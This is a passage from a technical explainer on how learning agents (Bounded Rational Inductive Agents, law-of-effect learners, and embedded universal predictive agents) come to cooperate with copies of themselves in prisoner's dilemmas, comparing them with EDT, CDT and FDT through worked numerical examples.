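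Oesterheld gives Filan an example with two boxes. For each percentage point of probability that the learner gives to choosing the left box, someone puts a million dollars in each box. The right box gets one extra dollar. A learner that always chooses left gets $100 million each time, but the right box would have given it a dollar more. A regret minimizer therefore learns to choose right and ends up with $1.

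This fits Oesterheld and colleagues' view that BRIAs generally act in line with EDT, even though the criterion isn't defined in terms of expected payoffs. But promises differ from EDT's conditional expectations in three ways.

- A promise can be too low. If a hypothesis promises 0.5 for cooperating with a copy, its record rises by 0.17 in every test, and the criterion doesn't penalize this. Competition may close the gap. Oesterheld tells Filan that if the options pay 5 and 10 and enough hypotheses can work this out, one of them will bid the full 10 and barely break even.
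- The agent doesn't need an accurate estimate for defecting. Once it expects 2/3, it never has to test "defect and get 1/3", although this promise is correct. It only has to learn that hypotheses promising more than 2/3 for defecting don't deliver.
- A promise is simply a number attached to a recommendation, so it is defined even for a move the agent is certain not to make. An EDT agent has no conditional probability to use in that case.

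A BRIA therefore passes the first test in this game, although its beliefs are about rewards and only indirectly about the opponent.

### Whether the agent knows why the moves match

The hypothesis "cooperate and get 2/3" doesn't have to refer to an opponent. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 2/3 for pressing one button and 1/3 for pressing another, with no second player. A BRIA would learn to press the first button in the same way it learns to cooperate with its copy. The criterion involves only choices, estimates, promises and rewards, so it applies to both situations in the same way.

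Whether this matters depends partly on one's decision theory. A defender of EDT may be satisfied that cooperating goes with higher rewards, whatever the reason, while a defender of FDT also wants the two moves to depend on the same procedure. But it matters in practice on either view. An agent that knows why the moves match can anticipate that they may stop matching, for instance when the two runs receive different inputs, while an agent that relies on "cooperate and get 2/3" finds this out only after its rewards drop.

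A hypothesis can include the reason to cooperate by comparing the two players' code and inputs, and promising 2/3 for cooperating only if they are identical. It couldn't reliably predict the copy's move by running the copy, because a BRIA's choices take more computation than its hypotheses can carry out. But the comparison is enough to show that both players will make the same move, even without predicting which one. BRIA theory allows such hypotheses but doesn't require the agent to prefer them to simpler ones that keep the same promises.

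Because a BRIA is myopic, it can't value cooperating as a way to make its opponent cooperate later. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a BRIA could look further ahead by treating an episode of, say, ten steps as a single decision. A high promise for cooperating could then reflect either the match between copies or the opponent's later response.

Filan also asks whether some of Oesterheld's work, particularly on commitments made before bargaining, is a roundabout way of arriving at FDT. Oesterheld says it may be, but that FDT and updateless decision theory are not fully specified, especially for several agents. He finds it very unclear what they recommend when a game has more than one equilibrium. FDT's explanation of why copies' moves match is therefore most useful when a player already knows its opponent is a copy, and less useful to a learner that has to work out how its opponent is related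 to it.

### Meeting a copy for the first time

The guarantees for BRIAs hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a rational agent must learn to bet 50-50 on remote binary digits of π, but need not do so "out-of-the-box". Likewise, the agent must learn to cooperate with a copy but need not do so from the start.

The criterion doesn't determine what the agent should do in any particular round. Suppose a BRIA plays its copy repeatedly and cooperates in round 500. If both players defected in that round instead, and every other round stayed the same, the agent would still be a BRIA, because the change affects each hypothesis's record by a limited amount and has no effect on long-run averages. The theory therefore explains how an agent can learn to cooperate, but it doesn't imply that defecting against a copy in a single game is a mistake.

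Experience with other games could still help. The descriptions of a BRIA's options can contain any information, including that the other player is an exact copy. Consider a hypothesis that we can call the *copy rule*:

- If the description says that the opponent is an exact copy and the game is symmetric, look only at the outcomes where both players make the same move. Recommend the move with the highest payoff among these, and promise that payoff.
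- In every other problem, promise 0.

Suppose the agent first plays a hunting game in which two copies get 0.9 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. The copy rule recommends the stag and promises 0.9. In a pricing game, two copies get 0.6 each if both set a high price and 0.2 each if both set a low one, so the rule recommends a high price and promises 0.6. The agent gets the promised reward whenever it follows the rule, so it can reject the rule only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least as high as the rule's promise in every game against a copy, including games it has never played. If the prisoner's dilemma comes up for the first time after that, the agent expects at least 2/3.

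This doesn't guarantee cooperation, for two reasons. First, no theorem establishes when "some round" will come, so it might be the tenth or the ten-billionth. Second, an agent can expect 2/3 without cooperating. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.7 could win the auction in that round, leaving the agent with 1/3.

If games against copies become rare enough, the agent can even defect in all of them. Suppose they occur only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is 19 times in the first million rounds. The first hypothesis in the auction recommends defecting in these games and promises 0.7, and no other hypothesis bids that much in them. Each win costs it 0.7 − 0.33 = 0.37. With the allowance of 1/*n* in round *n* described earlier, it receives about 0.7 between consecutive games against copies, so it can always afford to win again. The agent still meets the criterion, because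 it overestimates its reward in a vanishing share of rounds.

If the agent meets a copy in, say, every tenth round, and some efficient hypothesis finds and correctly promises the highest obtainable reward in the other rounds, the agent must cooperate in all but a vanishing share of the games against its copy. How well the lesson carries over therefore depends on how often the agent meets a copy.

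Oesterheld tells Filan that one can estimate how fast a particular BRIA learns by making further assumptions about it. He says the speed depends mainly on two factors. The first is how soon the agent starts giving money to the right hypothesis, which he compares to the prior probability of the correct hypothesis in Bayesian learning. For example, if the task is to decide whether a network contains three points all connected to each other, a hypothesis can check every set of three, but this doesn't help until that hypothesis has money. The second is how much else the agent explores, since a larger allowance also funds bad hypotheses.

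The same record of success can also support conflicting recommendations. Suppose a rival hypothesis agrees with the copy rule for the first hundred games, then recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1. By then, the agent has received every reward that either hypothesis promised. The rival promises more for the next game, so the agent may follow it and get 1/3. Every method of learning from experience faces this problem. In a BRIA's auction, the influence of such rivals depends on how much allowance the designer gives them.

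### Opponents that are not copies

The copy rule passes the fourth test because it promises nothing when the opponent isn't a copy. More generally, if the descriptions identify which opponents are copies, a BRIA can learn to treat copies differently from other opponents, because its hypotheses can specialize. By contrast, Oesterheld tells Filan, regret minimizers generally learn only which expert is best overall.

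If the descriptions don't identify the opponent, a BRIA can't make this distinction. Suppose a share *c* of its opponents are exact copies, the rest always defect, and the agent can't predict which kind comes next. Cooperating earns 2*c*/3 on average and defecting earns 1/3, so cooperating is better when *c* is above 1/2. At *c* = 0.6, the agent learns to cooperate with nearly every opponent, including the defectors. An EDT agent with the same information would do the same, and neither would be making an error in reasoning. But a BRIA's cooperation doesn't prove that it has recognized a copy.

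A BRIA might also fail to cooperate with an opponent that reasons in almost the same way. Oesterheld explains that a defecting hypothesis can't exploit an exact copy, because the same hypothesis wins the copy's auction too. Against a less similar opponent, a hypothesis could base its recommendation on something the opponent doesn't share, such as the colour of a pixel on the wall, and sometimes defect while the opponent cooperates. This would undermine cooperation. That outcome is reasonable against a stranger, but it could also occur between near-copies that merely tested cooperation at different times. An agent that tried cooperating in round 40 would get nothing if its near-copy didn't try it until round 41.

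Filan asks about agents that differ only in details, such as the order of their hypotheses. Oesterheld says even this case is hard to predict. In his experiments in this kind of setting, the agents generally learned to defect, but their hypotheses were relatively simple and didn't try to coordinate with the other agent's. He suggests that a designer could let hypotheses request tests at particular times, so that both agents tested cooperation in the same rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that different BRIAs can learn to cooperate with each other, but Oesterheld is unsure whether they would do so without a designer tuning the auctions to be nearly exact copies.

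### Repeating what has worked

*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simpler account of how a learner could come to reason like an EDT agent. We can never observe what a different choice would have led to, so decision theories are hard to test by experiment. But an agent can still follow the law of effect, by doing whatever was followed by high rewards in past problems "of a similar structure". Oesterheld shows that an agent that learns this way ends up following EDT. He calls the result trivial to prove, but notes that people often find it surprising.

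Suppose an agent has played 20 games against exact copies. It earned 2/3 in each of the 5 games where it cooperated and 1/3 in each of the 15 where it defected. Its average reward for each move is an estimate of EDT's conditional expectation for that move, so it cooperates in the next game. Like a BRIA, the agent passes the first test without having to know why the moves match.

The third and fourth tests depend on which past problems count as similar. In its first prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent can cooperate if it groups the game with other games against copies, but it will defect if it groups the game with earlier prisoner's dilemmas against strangers who defected. The rule doesn't determine which grouping to use. A BRIA has to test competing hypotheses about this. The hypotheses' promises also correct for the differences between problems that can mislead an agent comparing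 average rewards.

The choice of grouping can reverse the result when the copies have their own random numbers. For example, both players might have cooperated with probability 0.9 in half of the past games and 0.1 in the other half.

| Past games considered | Average after cooperating | Average after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Probability 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| All games | 0.55 | 0.45 |

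Defecting earned 1/3 more within each half of the games, but cooperating appears to earn more over all of them, because most of the cooperation happened when the copy was cooperating too. An agent that knows its current probability of cooperating and looks only at games with that probability will defect. This agrees with what Bell and colleagues proved for learners with accurate estimates, and with what EDT recommends to an agent that is certain of its own probability.

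Another assumption is that the rewards reflect what actually happened. An overseer might calculate the rewards instead, as in Oesterheld's 2019 paper on approval-directed agents. If the overseer follows CDT, the assumption fails, and defecting always scores 1/3 more than cooperating. An agent that repeats whatever has scored well will then learn to defect, even against an exact copy.

### Agents that predict their own moves

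*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that comes closer to having the thought itself. Most models of learning agents separate the agent from its environment and have it predict only the environment, but this agent also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses, called a *universe*, describes both how the agent will act and what will happen to it. The agent gives each universe a weight and updates the weights based on both what it observes and what it does.

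Suppose the agent gives the following weights to four universes before a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

To evaluate cooperating, the agent discards the universes in which it defects. In the remaining ones, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.6. The same calculation for defecting gives a probability of 0.1 that the opponent cooperates, so defecting is worth 0.4 and the agent cooperates. If the agent is certain that the opponent is an exact copy, the two universes where the moves differ have no weight, and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.

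This passes the first test more directly than a BRIA's promises do, because the agent can derive "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate" from its beliefs about the world. As Meulemans and colleagues say, this is an EDT calculation. A CDT agent with the same weights would not update on its own action, so it would expect the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.5 either way and would defect.

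On the second test, Meulemans and colleagues explain why an agent's beliefs about itself and others should be linked. Two agents may share an origin, such as two AI systems built from the same base model, or they may have arrived separately at similar solutions to the same task. A preference for simple hypotheses also favours such links, because a universe containing two copies of one program has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated programs. An agent can therefore expect the other to behave as it does without having seen both agents play before.

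Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by how much information the agent's policy carries about its environment, including other agents. With the weights in the table, it carries 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for an exact copy whose move is initially a 50-50 guess. They prove that if the policy and environment are independent, so that the measure is 0, the agent behaves like an ordinary agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. The amount of information doesn't show why the link exists. It would also be 0.53 bits for an opponent that made the *opposite* move 90 percent of the time, and the agent should defect against that opponent. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the link could in principle be arbitrary and unrelated to similarity.

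This framework handles the third and fourth tests through the agent's initial weights. An agent with proof that it faces an exact copy can cooperate in its first game, and one that considers its opponent's move independent of its own will defect. Choosing the weights is difficult. Meulemans and colleagues require every possible history to have nonzero probability, so that the agent can evaluate moves it doesn't expect to make. One way to ensure this is to include a universe where everything happens at random.

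A small change in the weights can then change whether an agent cooperates. Suppose an agent that has no proof about its opponent gives weight 0.99 to a universe where both players defect and 0.01 to one where each tosses a coin. Cooperation occurs only in the coin-toss universe, so the agent's expected payoff if it cooperates is 0.333. Its expected payoff if it defects is 0.335, so it defects. But if it moves 0.001 of the weight from mutual defection to a universe where both cooperate, the expected payoff from cooperating rises to 0.389, and it cooperates.

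Experience corrects some of these weights. If the true universe starts with a positive weight, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, and its total prediction error has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that weight. BRIA theory has no comparable bound. But the convergence applies only to what actually happens, so an agent that always defects can go on believing that its opponent would exploit it if it cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove that their agents approach a state where each does nearly the best it can given its own beliefs, but they need further conditions to show that these choices also fit how similar the agents really are. A BRIA can't ignore cooperation in this way, because it has to test a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the BRIA expects.

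It is also hard to ensure that the true universe has positive weight. That universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on the weights, so changing them can change which universe is true. Meulemans and colleagues solve this for idealized agents by extending reflective oracles and constructing a new kind of predictor. A BRIA can run on an ordinary computer, and none of its hypotheses has to describe the whole world.

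Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT partly because it makes cooperation possible where CDT doesn't, so their agents' cooperation is not independent evidence that EDT is right. Their other reason was that current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities, which EDT needs. They set FDT aside because it is hard to formalize for agents that make a sequence of decisions and is less closely related to those models.

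A language model learns to predict text about actions and their results, so it may be able to estimate what its copy will do given its own move. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers usually use this predictive model only as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's behaviour according to past rewards. The model could therefore be able to predict that its copy will match its move, but still learn to choose without using that prediction.
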